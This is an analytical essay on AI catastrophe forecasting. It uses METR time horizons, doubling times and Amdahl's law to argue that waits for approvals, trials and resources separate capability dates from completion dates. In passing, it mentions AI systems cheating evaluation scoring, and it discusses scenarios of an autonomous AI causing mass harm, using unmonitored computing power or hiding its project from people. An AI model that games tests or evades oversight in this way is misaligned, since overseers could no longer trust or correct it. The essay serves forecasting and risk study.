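# Waiting time in AI catastrophe scenarios: why human working hours do not give an arrival date

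## How a catastrophe scenario is turned into working hours and then into a date

An AI catastrophe scenario describes how an AI system, acting on its own, could cause enormous harm. One threshold forecasters use is the death of 100 million people, or something worse. There are no past events of this kind from which to estimate when the first might come. Some forecasters instead estimate how many hours of skilled human labour the scenario would require, compare that with the length of task the best AI systems can handle today, and extend the trend in task length until it reaches the required number of hours. This gives a capability date, when an AI system could do the hardest active work in the scenario. The completion date, by which the scenario could have run its course, comes later because even a very capable system may have to wait.

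Renewing a passport shows the difference between working and waiting. Filling in the form and taking the photograph might take an hour, and then the passport office needs, say, four weeks. The hour is working time, which is the time a skilled person spends working on a task. The four weeks are waiting time, when the task cannot advance because something outside the worker has not yet happened. Elapsed time is the calendar time from start to end, including both work and waiting, so here it is four weeks and an hour. An applicant who does the paperwork ten times faster saves 54 minutes and gets the passport on about the same day.

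Catastrophe scenarios contain the same mixture. An AI system may have to wait for people to trust it, for money to accumulate, for chips, power and robots to arrive, or for replies, approvals and experimental results. The usual calculation has no separate entry for any of these four kinds of wait. It uses working hours, and relies on one measurement in particular.

### How METR measures a time horizon

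The measurement comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed describing an AI system by its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

The researchers began by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average. These professionals made more than 800 attempts at a suite of 170 tasks, for a total of 2,529 hours. The tasks take from about a second to 30 hours. Looking up a simple fact takes a minute, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and a demanding piece of performance engineering takes eight hours. The length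 of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times, an average that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For 21 tasks without human timings, the researchers used their own estimates. Every task is self-contained and involves no waiting for another person.

AI systems then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and the researchers marked every run as a success or a failure. For each system they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that links the chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

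p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the system completes the task, and t is the task's length in human time. The fit gives the slope β, which sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% time horizon. When a task is as long as the horizon, log h − log t is zero, so p is σ(0), or one half.

With natural logarithms and β = 1, the formula reduces to p = h / (h + t). A system with a 16-hour horizon would then complete a 4-hour task 80% of the time and a 64-hour task 20% of the time. For a 2,000-hour task the formula gives a 0.8% chance, though this extends the curve far beyond any task that METR has timed. The chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, but results also vary between tasks of similar length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, gives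 the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI system can manage, using human working hours as the unit. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that the time horizon of AI systems is "the amount of serial human labor they can replace with a 50% success rate", where "serial" means that each step builds on the one before. He was correcting many people's belief that the horizon is how long a system can run without help. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a system with a 16-hour horizon may need far less than 16 hours to do a task that takes a person that long.

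### Where the trend stands

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded horizons for later models: about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The method needs some tasks that a system fails, and METR's suite had almost none left.

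The doubling time, which is how long the best horizon takes to double, matters more to a forecast than any single horizon measurement. For 2019 to 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Later estimates are near four months, which is also the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is hard to tell whether growth has really sped up that much. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee warned in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

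Outside checks support the doubling time of METR's time horizons more than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

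*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a different weakness after refitting data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take humans longer are hardly more difficult for AI systems between about 2 and 30 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best systems passed through the easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the growth in time horizons during that period may have required little improvement in ability. This is a reason for caution about assuming that the same growth rate will continue.

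*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, came out on November 20, 2026 and focuses on skills relevant to AI research. Its title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Progress remains exponential on some capabilities, but the systems are weaker on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Even so, the newest systems were "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

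### From 2,000 hours to a date

One version of the calculation, from 2025, considers only AI systems that act autonomously, not people who use AI as a weapon. Causing a catastrophe would probably take decades or even centuries of skilled human labour, but to be cautious the calculation assumes a minimum of one working year, or 2,000 hours. An AI system would then need a horizon of at least 2,000 hours. The best systems in 2025 had a horizon of about two hours, so the horizon would have to grow 1,000-fold, which is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). At one doubling every six months, that would take five years, which points to about 2030.

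The calculation was meant to reassure readers about the short term. To reach one year within six months, the horizon would have had to double every two or three weeks. By this estimate, even the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, equalled only about a year of ordinary progress, so five advances of that size would have had to arrive almost at once. The estimated chance of a one-year horizon within six months was around 3%, including an allowance for unknown factors.

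The starting point has since moved to 16 hours, which leaves a 125-fold gap to 2,000 hours, or about seven doublings. Counting from May 2026, seven doublings end in September 2028 at four months each (28 months) or in June 2030 at seven months each (49 months). The slower trend gives about the same date as the 2025 version, and the faster one gives a date nearly two years earlier.

In general, the number of months needed is D × log₂(L / h), where D is the doubling time in months, L is the required task length and h is the present horizon. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of L / h, even large errors in L or h move the date only moderately.

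| Required task length | Gap from 16 hours | Doublings | Months, doubling every 4 | Months, doubling every 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 5 | 9 |
| 167 hours (a month) | 10-fold | 3.4 | 14 | 24 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 125-fold | 7.0 | 28 | 49 |
| 20,000 hours (ten years) | 1,250-fold | 10.3 | 41 | 72 |
| 200,000 hours (a century) | 12,500-fold | 13.6 | 54 | 95 |

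Raising the labour from a year to a century multiplies the hours by a hundred and adds a little over two years to the wait if the doubling time is four months. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found changes the wait by five months at that pace, and by eight months if the doubling time is seven months. The wait depends on the logarithm of the hours but is directly proportional to the doubling time. For the 2,000-hour row, a doubling time of seven months instead of four adds 21 months.

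The date also depends on which horizon the calculation starts from. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar, and that a system that fails half the time at the hardest part of a plan is poorly suited to carrying it out. At 80% success, the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview falls to about four hours. Starting there adds two doublings, so a 2,000-hour horizon is 36 or 63 months away. In practice the correction could be larger or smaller. A 50% success rate is enough for someone who can retry a failed step, but a plan that cannot survive a single failure may need far more than 80%, and METR's task suite is too small to measure horizons at 99%.

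The kind of work matters at least as much. METR's tasks are mostly software, and Kwa reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, in which a system operates a screen as a person would. If a scenario depended on visual computer use and the ratio held, the estimate would include five to seven more doublings.

Figures from inside AI companies also suggest a lower starting point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours on real work, which brings back the earlier thousandfold gap to 2,000 hours. Naam's estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* are lower still. For 80% success on real work, he estimates a task length of about 16 minutes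 at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the AI systems' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Going from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours takes nearly 13 doublings, or more than four years even at four months each. Naam also argues that this real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict.

Naam's case is stronger on how long a task AI agents can do than on how fast that length is growing. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, against 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of task they could do at a given, fairly low rate of success had therefore more than doubled in seven months. A low starting point also adds less delay than it seems to because, as Naam notes, a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings.

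### Whether 2,000 hours is the right number

The weakest point of the calculation so far is that it treats a catastrophe as one long task. A person would need far more than a year to write a billion words of fiction, yet an AI system can write that many without a time horizon anywhere near 2,000 hours, because it can write them a piece at a time. The calculation should instead use the indivisible task length, which is the working time of the longest part of a plan that cannot be split into independent pieces.

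METR likewise treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people or many copies of an AI system could share the work. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. By this definition, a scenario's total labour, whether a year or a century, is the wrong quantity to compare with a horizon, and the lower rows of the table mean little.

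People who raise this objection doubt that any part of a catastrophe requires a year of unbroken work, and some doubt that indivisible year-long tasks exist at all. They think it plausible that the first AI systems with reliable one-month horizons will be no more limited by task length than people are, and they see a small chance that this is already true at one week. In the table, a one-month horizon arrives 14 to 24 months after May 2026 and a one-week horizon 5 to 9 months after. Reliable horizons would arrive later, because reliability requires more than 50% success.

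The objection is right about which quantity matters, but it doesn't establish how large that quantity is. A person or system has to coordinate a large plan and revise it as parts fail, which is much more like METR's debugging example than a series of separate problems. Nobody has timed this work, and it might take a week of active thought or many months. Even if task length stops being an obstacle, the system would still need technical skill, the ability to follow a plan without blundering, access to unmonitored computing power, and some inclination to do harm. A time horizon partly measures the first two but not the last two.

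The 2025 calculation came with two caveats. Translating time horizons into dangerous levels of general ability might be a mistake. The trend might also bend upwards, because a system that has mastered one-week tasks may already have most of what it needs for one-year tasks. Kwa argues that a system with fully general intelligence should have no upper limit on task length, so growth should at some point become faster than exponential. Nobody knows how much faster. In the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI timelines, changing the one parameter that governs this can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

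Kwa calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught" because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most months-long human work involves other people. If an AI system had a three-year horizon, METR could not tell whether the system could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or only a person who needs none, because none of METR's tasks involve interacting with a human.

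## How waiting is counted when a task is given a length

A forecaster can compare METR's 16-hour horizon with a scenario's 2,000 hours only if both figures count time in the same way. A counting method that doubles both the required length L and the horizon h does not change the arrival date, but one that doubles only L delays it by one doubling time. Whether to count waiting in a scenario's hours therefore depends on whether METR's timings include it.

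The same task can have very different lengths even when it involves no waiting. Kwa and colleagues took a few real problems from one of METR's software projects and timed both its maintainers and outside contractors on them. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long overall. AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR's hours measure how long a skilled newcomer takes. If insiders estimated a scenario's labour from their own working speed, their figure could be 5 to 18 times too low. At a doubling time of four months, that could make the predicted date 9 to 17 months too early.

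### What METR's clock covers

Most of METR's tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection of problems in programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Human contractors attempted these tasks in the same computing environment as the AI systems, while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible and paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times. The task lengths come from the 286 usable successes among about 460 attempts.

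In RE-Bench, a set of seven research problems in machine learning, contractors had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. METR gives every RE-Bench task a length of eight hours, and an AI system succeeds if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the task. METR built a separate timer for the shortest tasks, which take seconds, because the usual set-up would have added a few seconds to tens of seconds. This timer starts once a person has read the general instructions and stops when they choose an answer.

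Kwa and colleagues explain the scores, the bonuses and the precautions against cheating, but they give no rule for counting breaks or the minutes a contractor spends watching a program run. They refer to the separate HCAST and RE-Bench papers for further details, so the contractors may still have had one. One RE-Bench problem is to turn GPT-2 into a chatbot by training it further, and another is to predict the best settings for a large training run by doing much smaller ones. In both, a person has to start a run and wait for the result. Unless METR stopped the clock, that wait counts toward the eight hours.

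METR staff also watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how contractors spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to carry out a standard networking procedure. METR's hours therefore already include a good deal besides solving the problem, though neither finding concerns waiting.

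Time spent watching programs run probably makes little difference to the forecast. Suppose that contractors spent two of the eight hours on a typical long task this way. Counting only active hours would shorten the task to six hours and an AI system's horizon by a quarter. The forecast would then move later by less than two months if the horizon doubles every four months, or by about three months if it doubles every seven. Even if half of all timed hours were idle, the delay would be one doubling time.

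Other choices about timing have effects of a similar size. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that using an ordinary average of the human times instead of the geometric mean would make task lengths about 25% longer. Treating a failed attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than the person spent on it would also lengthen them, while hiring top engineers would shorten them. In a March analysis, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for random error in the task lengths might cut the best systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%. A 30% cut delays the date by two months at the faster doubling time and by nearly four at the slower one. A 60% cut delays it by five and nine months respectively.

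A convention for counting time matters more if its effect varies with task length, because it then changes the doubling time as well. Kwa and colleagues saw this in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. Annotators had estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Four repairs estimated at under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while two repairs in the one-to-four-hour group took between two and three hours. The estimates made easy tasks look too short, so weaker, older AI systems appeared to have very short time horizons. This may be why the doubling time was about 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

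Idle time could distort the trend in the same way. If a one-hour task included three minutes of watching programs run, and an eight-hour task included four hours of it, the longer task would be three doublings longer in clock time. Active work would grow from 57 minutes to four hours, which is just over two doublings. A doubling time of four months measured in clock time would then be nearly six months measured in active work. Kwa and colleagues don't report how much idle time their tasks contain at each length, so the size of this distortion is unknown.

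### Waiting for machines and waiting for people

In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues list five ways METR's tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task. No task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few carry a penalty for a single mistake. The environment typically doesn't change until the person or AI system acts.

The features of METR's tasks that matter most for waiting are that they involve no other agents and that nothing changes until the worker acts. A contractor therefore had nothing to wait for except the result of a program already started. METR paid contractors for up to eight hours on a task, so a timed attempt could hardly include a wait longer than a working day. Most of METR's longer tasks have no human timings, and their lengths are estimates.

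The 16-hour horizon therefore probably includes some waiting for machines and almost no waiting for people. To be comparable, a scenario's hours should count waiting the same way. The measurement doesn't include weeks spent waiting for someone's approval, so adding them to L would make the scenario look harder than METR's data can justify.

To find out how much the missing features of real work matter, Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for "messiness", giving one point for each of 16 features that they expected to make real tasks harder. One is a changing environment, meaning that for a significant part of the task, conditions relevant to success change even if the AI system does nothing. Another is real-time coordination, either with other agents or services or among several processes running at once. A task that requires several training runs in parallel earns the coordination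 point, but one that only requires monitoring a single run does not.

These two features are the closest thing in METR's data to the conditions under which people usually wait, but neither is quite the same as waiting. A share price can move while a trader is thinking, even though the trader is not waiting for anything, and a passport applicant may wait four weeks during which nothing relevant changes.

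The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues would give "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15. Among tasks of equal length, the success rate was about 8% lower for each extra point. But the pace of improvement was similar on messy and clean tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both groups.

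This mildly supports extending the trend to messier work, because it suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. But a catastrophe scenario would surely score above 8, outside the range METR tested. The results are also only for the total score, so we can't tell from them whether changing environments or real-time coordination mattered on their own. And the 8% may be too high, since Kwa and colleagues chose features they expected to trouble current AI systems.

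### Rules that mention waiting

METR's definition of task length does not explicitly exclude waiting, but at least one framework that borrows it does. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from Meta for describing what AI agents should be able to do for their users. Part of it grades tasks by how long a competent person would need, in five tiers from less than a minute to more than a week. This measure counts only active time and excludes time the person would spend "passively waiting". By this rule, the passport renewal is a one-hour task whether the office takes four weeks or four months.

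The rule is clear for the passport but less clear for a training run. Someone who goes to lunch during the run is waiting passively, but someone who watches it for signs of trouble is arguably working. D'Oro and colleagues give no test for telling the two apart. Their top tier includes a robot that helps on a building site over several weeks, which belongs there only if its active work totals more than a week. Nobody has yet had to settle such cases to use the scheme, because it consists of descriptions and has no timings of its own.

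The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a software package for running AI evaluations, which has a more exact rule for timing AI systems. According to *Setting Limits*, a page of the package's manual, working time is clock time minus time spent waiting. Waiting includes queuing for a shared resource and the time until a person answers a question or approves an action. A running command counts as work. An evaluator can set separate limits on working time and clock time, for example ten minutes of work within 30 minutes on the clock.

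Even under this rule, the same training run can be counted at two different lengths. Inspect records three hours of work if an agent starts a three-hour run and waits for the command to finish, but none if the agent leaves the run in the background and spends those three hours waiting for a person's approval. Inspect can also time people. UK AISI's *Human Agent* describes commands that let a person stop and restart the task clock, so a careful worker could leave out every break. METR timed its HCAST contractors on a different platform, Vivaria, and nothing in Kwa and colleagues' account indicates that the contractors could pause the clock.

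| Does this time count towards the length? | METR's human timings | ADEPTS | Inspect, for AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active work on the task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waiting for a command or training run to finish | Probably, but no stated rule | No, if the person only waits | Usually |
| Waiting for a person's reply or approval | Hardly ever arises | No | No |

The three conventions differ on whether to count time spent waiting for machines, but in practice all three exclude time spent waiting for people. The disagreement about machines shifts the forecast by a few months at most in the examples above, but waits for people can last far longer than the work itself.

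### Why a month is 167 hours

People usually describe long projects in months or years, so converting their length to hours requires another convention. Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI systems would reach a one-month horizon, and they count a month as 167 working hours, which is a 2,000-hour working year divided by twelve. They use working hours because the horizon is based on human work time, and people can't work around the clock.

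They chose one month as a target partly because of a definition by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. His "one-month AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would outperform most knowledgeable people who had a month of working hours for the same task. Another reason is that new employees start to finish their training and become useful after roughly a month, so an AI system that can do month-long tasks might be able to learn a job as an employee does.

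A calendar month has about 730 hours. If Kwa and colleagues had used that figure, their target for a one-month horizon would have been 4.4 times as long and just over two doublings further away. At their doubling time of 207 days, their central estimate for reaching it would have moved from the middle of 2029 to about the autumn of 2030, with no change in what the AI systems could do.

The 167-hour month excludes nights and weekends but includes any idle time within office hours. An employee who spends a month on a project also sits in meetings and waits for colleagues. METR's contractors, with self-contained tasks and a bonus for speed, did very little of either. An ordinary month at the office may therefore contain much less than 167 hours of the kind of work METR times. But METR's contractors lacked the employee's knowledge of the project, so the same work would have taken them longer.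 These two errors are in opposite directions, and there is no good reason to expect them to cancel out.

### One task with three lengths

Suppose a homeowner applies for planning permission to extend a house. Drawing up the plans, filling in the forms and dealing with objections takes 40 hours of active work, but getting a decision takes six months because the homeowner has to wait for replies from the surveyor, the neighbours and the planning office.

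The task is 40 hours long if only active work counts, about 1,000 hours if it is counted as six months of full-time employment at 167 hours a month, and 4,380 hours if every hour of those six months counts. The table applies the earlier forecast formula to a 16-hour horizon, and its last column gives the chance of success from the simplified curve, p = h / (h + t).

| Length of the task | Doublings needed | Months, doubling every 4 | Months, doubling every 7 | Predicted success at a 16-hour horizon |
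|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (active work) | 1.3 | 5 | 9 | 29% |
| 1,000 hours (six months of full-time work) | 6.0 | 24 | 42 | 1.6% |
| 4,380 hours (clock time) | 8.1 | 32 | 57 | 0.4% |

The homeowner does the same things in every case, but the date changes. Counting from May 2026, the faster trend gives October 2026, May 2028 or January 2029, and the slower trend gives February 2027, November 2029 or February 2031.

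Of the three figures, 40 hours is the best for judging whether an AI system could do the work. METR's horizon includes almost no time spent waiting for people, so the task's length shouldn't either. The right figure may be lower than 40 hours, because if the drawings and the forms are independent, only the longer of the two counts towards the indivisible task length.

The 1,000-hour figure is useful for staffing, because it measures how much working time an employer would pay for if one person did nothing else for six months. It is also a fair measure when the person has to stay alert throughout, since a night guard who only watches for hours is still working. It is wrong for the planning application, because the homeowner can forget about the extension for weeks at a time.

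This is a risk for the 2,000 hours in the catastrophe calculation, because a "working year" can mean either 2,000 hours of effort or a project that would keep somebody employed for a year. If half of that year were spent waiting, the active work would be 1,000 hours and the capability date would come one doubling time earlier. If the proportions matched the planning example, only 80 hours would be active, and the date would come more than a year and a half earlier even at the faster doubling time. An estimate of this kind needs a clear definition of "working year".

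Someone who wants to know when the builders can start needs the clock time, which is six months from the start of the application to the decision. The horizon formula converts those same six months into eight doublings, as if an AI system had to become far more capable to wait that long.

### Hours and difficulty

Even with waiting left out, a task's length in hours is not a pure measure of its difficulty. David Rein, a METR researcher who worked on the time horizon paper, discussed this with Filan (2026) in *47*, an episode of the AI research podcast AXRP. Filan pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, about as long as a simple differential equation takes someone who knows how to solve it, but far fewer people know how to solve the equation. Rein replied that METR deliberately leaves expertise out of the measure, because other benchmarks already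 cover it and AI systems that can answer very hard questions still fail at fairly ordinary jobs.

In one of METR's own experiments, changes that made a task take people longer also made it easier for an AI system. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, then gave the files meaningless names and made the instructions vaguer. The time people needed, which METR uses as the task's length, rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for those exact words, failed to find them because the file used a slightly different name, and guessed. Without that clue, it searched more widely.

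Prices are no better a guide, though they ought to reflect an engineer's hours. OpenAI found no correlation between what clients paid for a set of freelance programming jobs and how often an AI system succeeded at them, and METR's January note does not explain why.

Rein suggested to Filan that METR may really be trying to measure something like the number of actions a task requires. Counting actions would exclude waiting, since four weeks in a passport office's queue add none. Rein also thought that actions would be harder to estimate than hours, and called the idea "mushy".

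## How long a plan takes when the thinking is fast and the waiting is not

A fast AI system gets through the active work in a plan sooner than a person, while the waits usually last as long as before. If w is a step's working time, s is the speed-up and c is the waiting time, the step takes

w / s + c

Both w and c have to be in calendar time. A person takes a year to work 2,000 hours, but an AI system working at the same hourly pace without stopping would take 83 days, a calendar speed-up of 4.4. Working faster within each hour multiplies that figure. Today's agents are already several times faster than people on tasks they can do. METR attributes this largely to their taking fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and look up fewer things. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, assumes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a future "powerful AI" would take in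 information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, though he adds that the software and the physical world around it might slow it down.

### The limit on a single path

Suppose a company is developing a medical device. Design and testing take 300 days of work at a person's pace, plus 200 days of waiting for trial results and approval. Each step depends on the one before, so the total time is the sum of their durations.

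| Speed-up | Days of work | Days of waiting | Total days | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (human speed) | 300 | 200 | 500 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 30 | 200 | 230 | 2.17 |
| 100 | 3 | 200 | 203 | 2.46 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 200 | 200 | 2.50 |

Thinking ten times faster than a human saves 270 days, and thinking a hundred times faster saves another 27. Any further increase in speed saves at most three more days.

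This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for computers with many processors. If f is the share of the original time that nobody can speed up, the overall gain is

1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

As s grows, the gain approaches 1/f. Here f is 200/500, or 0.4, so the gain cannot exceed 2.5. *AI's most important number has never been measured* (2026) applies the same rule to jobs. If a quarter of a job takes as long as before, the whole job can go at most four times faster.

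A forecast that starts from how long people would take can easily leave out the waits. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* raises this objection to AI 2027, a forecast of rapid progress towards AI that far exceeds the best people at every cognitive task. For most of its milestones, AI 2027 estimates how long the work would take without AI assistance and then how much AI would accelerate it. This method works only if the speed-up describes the whole process, including the waits. In the device example, a system that thinks ten times faster would speed up the whole process by a factor of 2.17, taking 230 days. Dividing all 500 days by ten would give 50 days instead.

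Today's AI agents already meet this limit on a scale of seconds. A typical agent sends a request to a tool such as a search engine, waits for the result, and then continues. *SPORK* (2026) found that these waits took up 16%, 19% and 37% of the elapsed time in three sets of tasks. An infinitely fast language model would therefore speed up the tasks by factors of about 6, 5 and 3.

Other measurements of the share disagree. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) attributes 71% to 98% of the running time to the language model. *AgentCgroup* (2026) puts the model's share at 40% to 45% for coding agents, partly because it also counts the time to start the agent and its software environment. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) covers ten applications and also finds that most of the time goes to things other than the model. So f varies a great deal with the task and with what the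 researchers count.

The share of time spent on tools also grows as the model gets faster. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) timed the same workloads on two computer systems, the second with a better graphics chip. The language model took about 88% of one workload's time on the first system and 77% on the second. If the tools took equally long on both, the model ran 2.2 times as fast on the second system, but the whole workload ran 1.9 times as fast.

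### When one wait hides another

Most plans have several chains of steps that join before the end. Each step starts when the last of the steps it depends on has finished, and it takes w/s + c. The whole plan takes as long as its longest chain, called the critical path, so shortening a step outside that chain doesn't make the plan finish sooner.

Suppose the company also needs a production line, which takes 60 days of planning and a 150-day wait for machinery. The company can set up the line while it designs and tests the device, and the device is ready to sell when both are done.

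| Speed-up | Design and testing | Production line | Whole plan | Whole plan without the 200-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 days | 210 days | 500 days | 300 days |
| 10 | 230 days | 156 days | 230 days | 156 days |
| 100 | 203 days | 151 days | 203 days | 151 days |

At human speed, removing the 200-day wait for trials and approval brings the launch forward by 200 days. At ten times that speed, it saves only 74 days, because the company then has to wait for machinery that previously arrived before it was needed.

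Speeding up the work alone can also change the critical path. Suppose a plan has two parallel paths, one with 400 days of work at human speed and the other with 100 days of waiting. The plan takes 400 days at human speed. If the work goes ten times faster, it takes only 40 days, but the plan still takes 100 because of the waiting. A list of bottlenecks drawn from human projects may therefore leave out the wait that would delay an AI system most.

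METR's evaluations are a small, real example of fast computation within a slower process. To measure a time horizon, its staff launch six runs of each task, about 1,000 in all. In theory the runs take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff often have to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. They then search the results for runs in which the AI system cheated the scoring, and several people check the suspicious ones before the final analysis. If the runs took no time, a one-week evaluation would still take six days and a two-week evaluation 13 days.

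Those extra days count as waiting time for the runs, but the staff spend much of that time working. Many waits are like this, with one worker's w including time that is c for another. If an AI system could do the checking, part of the wait would shrink along with the rest of the work.

How much would remain depends on how much of the checking needs human judgement. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats such judgement as the part of the work that, in Amdahl's law, can't be sped up. Its model assumes that people have to specify, verify and correct the work, and that the effort for each grows with the size of the task, so the human share doesn't become negligible in larger tasks. These assumptions suit a project with human supervisors better than one that an AI system hides from people.

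### Three ways round a wait

A wait can stop delaying the plan without getting shorter if it runs alongside other work, began earlier, or someone else supplies the result.

The device company could order its machinery before the trials end, at the risk of having to replace it if the results force a redesign. Overlapping work and waiting helps a slow worker more than a fast one. If the 300 days of design work and the 200-day wait could run at the same time, that path would fall from 500 days to 300 at human speed. At tenfold speed the work takes only 30 days, so the path would fall from 230 days to 200. A very fast system has more to gain from running waits in parallel. Two independent 100-day waits, started together, take 100 days instead of 200.

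An earlier start can save more. An AI system that takes over the device project 150 days into the 200-day wait has only 50 days left. Many waits take little skill to start, so people or weaker AI systems can start them long before any system can do the hardest work, even without the later plan in mind. Software waits can also be started early. In *AgentCgroup*'s measurements, starting the agent and its environment took 31% to 48% of the total time, and an operator who kept prepared environments ready could do much of that work before the task began. Preparing early is harder when the agent decides what it needs as it goes along. *SPORK* points out that earlier techniques for speeding up a model's writing don't start its tools any sooner.

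The company could also buy the rights to a device that has already passed its trials, in which case another firm has already waited the 200 days. Existing factories, savings and reputations also result from waiting that somebody has already done. This only works if the result exists and its owner hands it over or fails to protect it, and getting it may take another wait.

Adding up every wait in a scenario therefore overestimates its duration. But it is just as wrong to assume that a wait adds no time because someone could in principle have started it earlier.

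### What more copies can do

Many copies of an AI system can run at once, which helps when the wait comes from a shortage of workers. METR's 1,000 runs fit into about a day because they don't depend on one another. When each step depends on the result of the previous one, extra copies help only if they can reduce the number of steps.

Suppose researchers want to find the lowest of 64 doses that works, they know the highest one does, and each test takes a month. If they test one dose at a time and halve the range after each result, they need six months. With three tests at once, they can cut the range to a quarter each month and finish in three months. With seven at once, they finish in two. With 63 at once, they finish in one month, and adding more tests can't shorten that. Making more copies of an AI also doesn't create the laboratories needed to run these tests.

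Waits for people follow a similar pattern. If any one of a thousand investors will do, a thousand copies of the AI can approach them all at once and wait only for the first to agree. If a particular official has to sign, a thousand copies wait as long as one would. If everyone has to agree, the wait lasts until the slowest person does.

Even waiting for computers can take long enough to matter. In the web-browsing tasks that *SPORK* measured, the median tool call took 1.19 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more. If the delays were independent, an agent that made 20 such calls at once and needed every result would have a 64% chance of waiting at least 70 seconds.

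Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, makes the general argument using the example of a factory that builds robots. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Similarly, more computing power lets researchers run more experiments at the same time, but making each experiment finish sooner requires something like faster chips.

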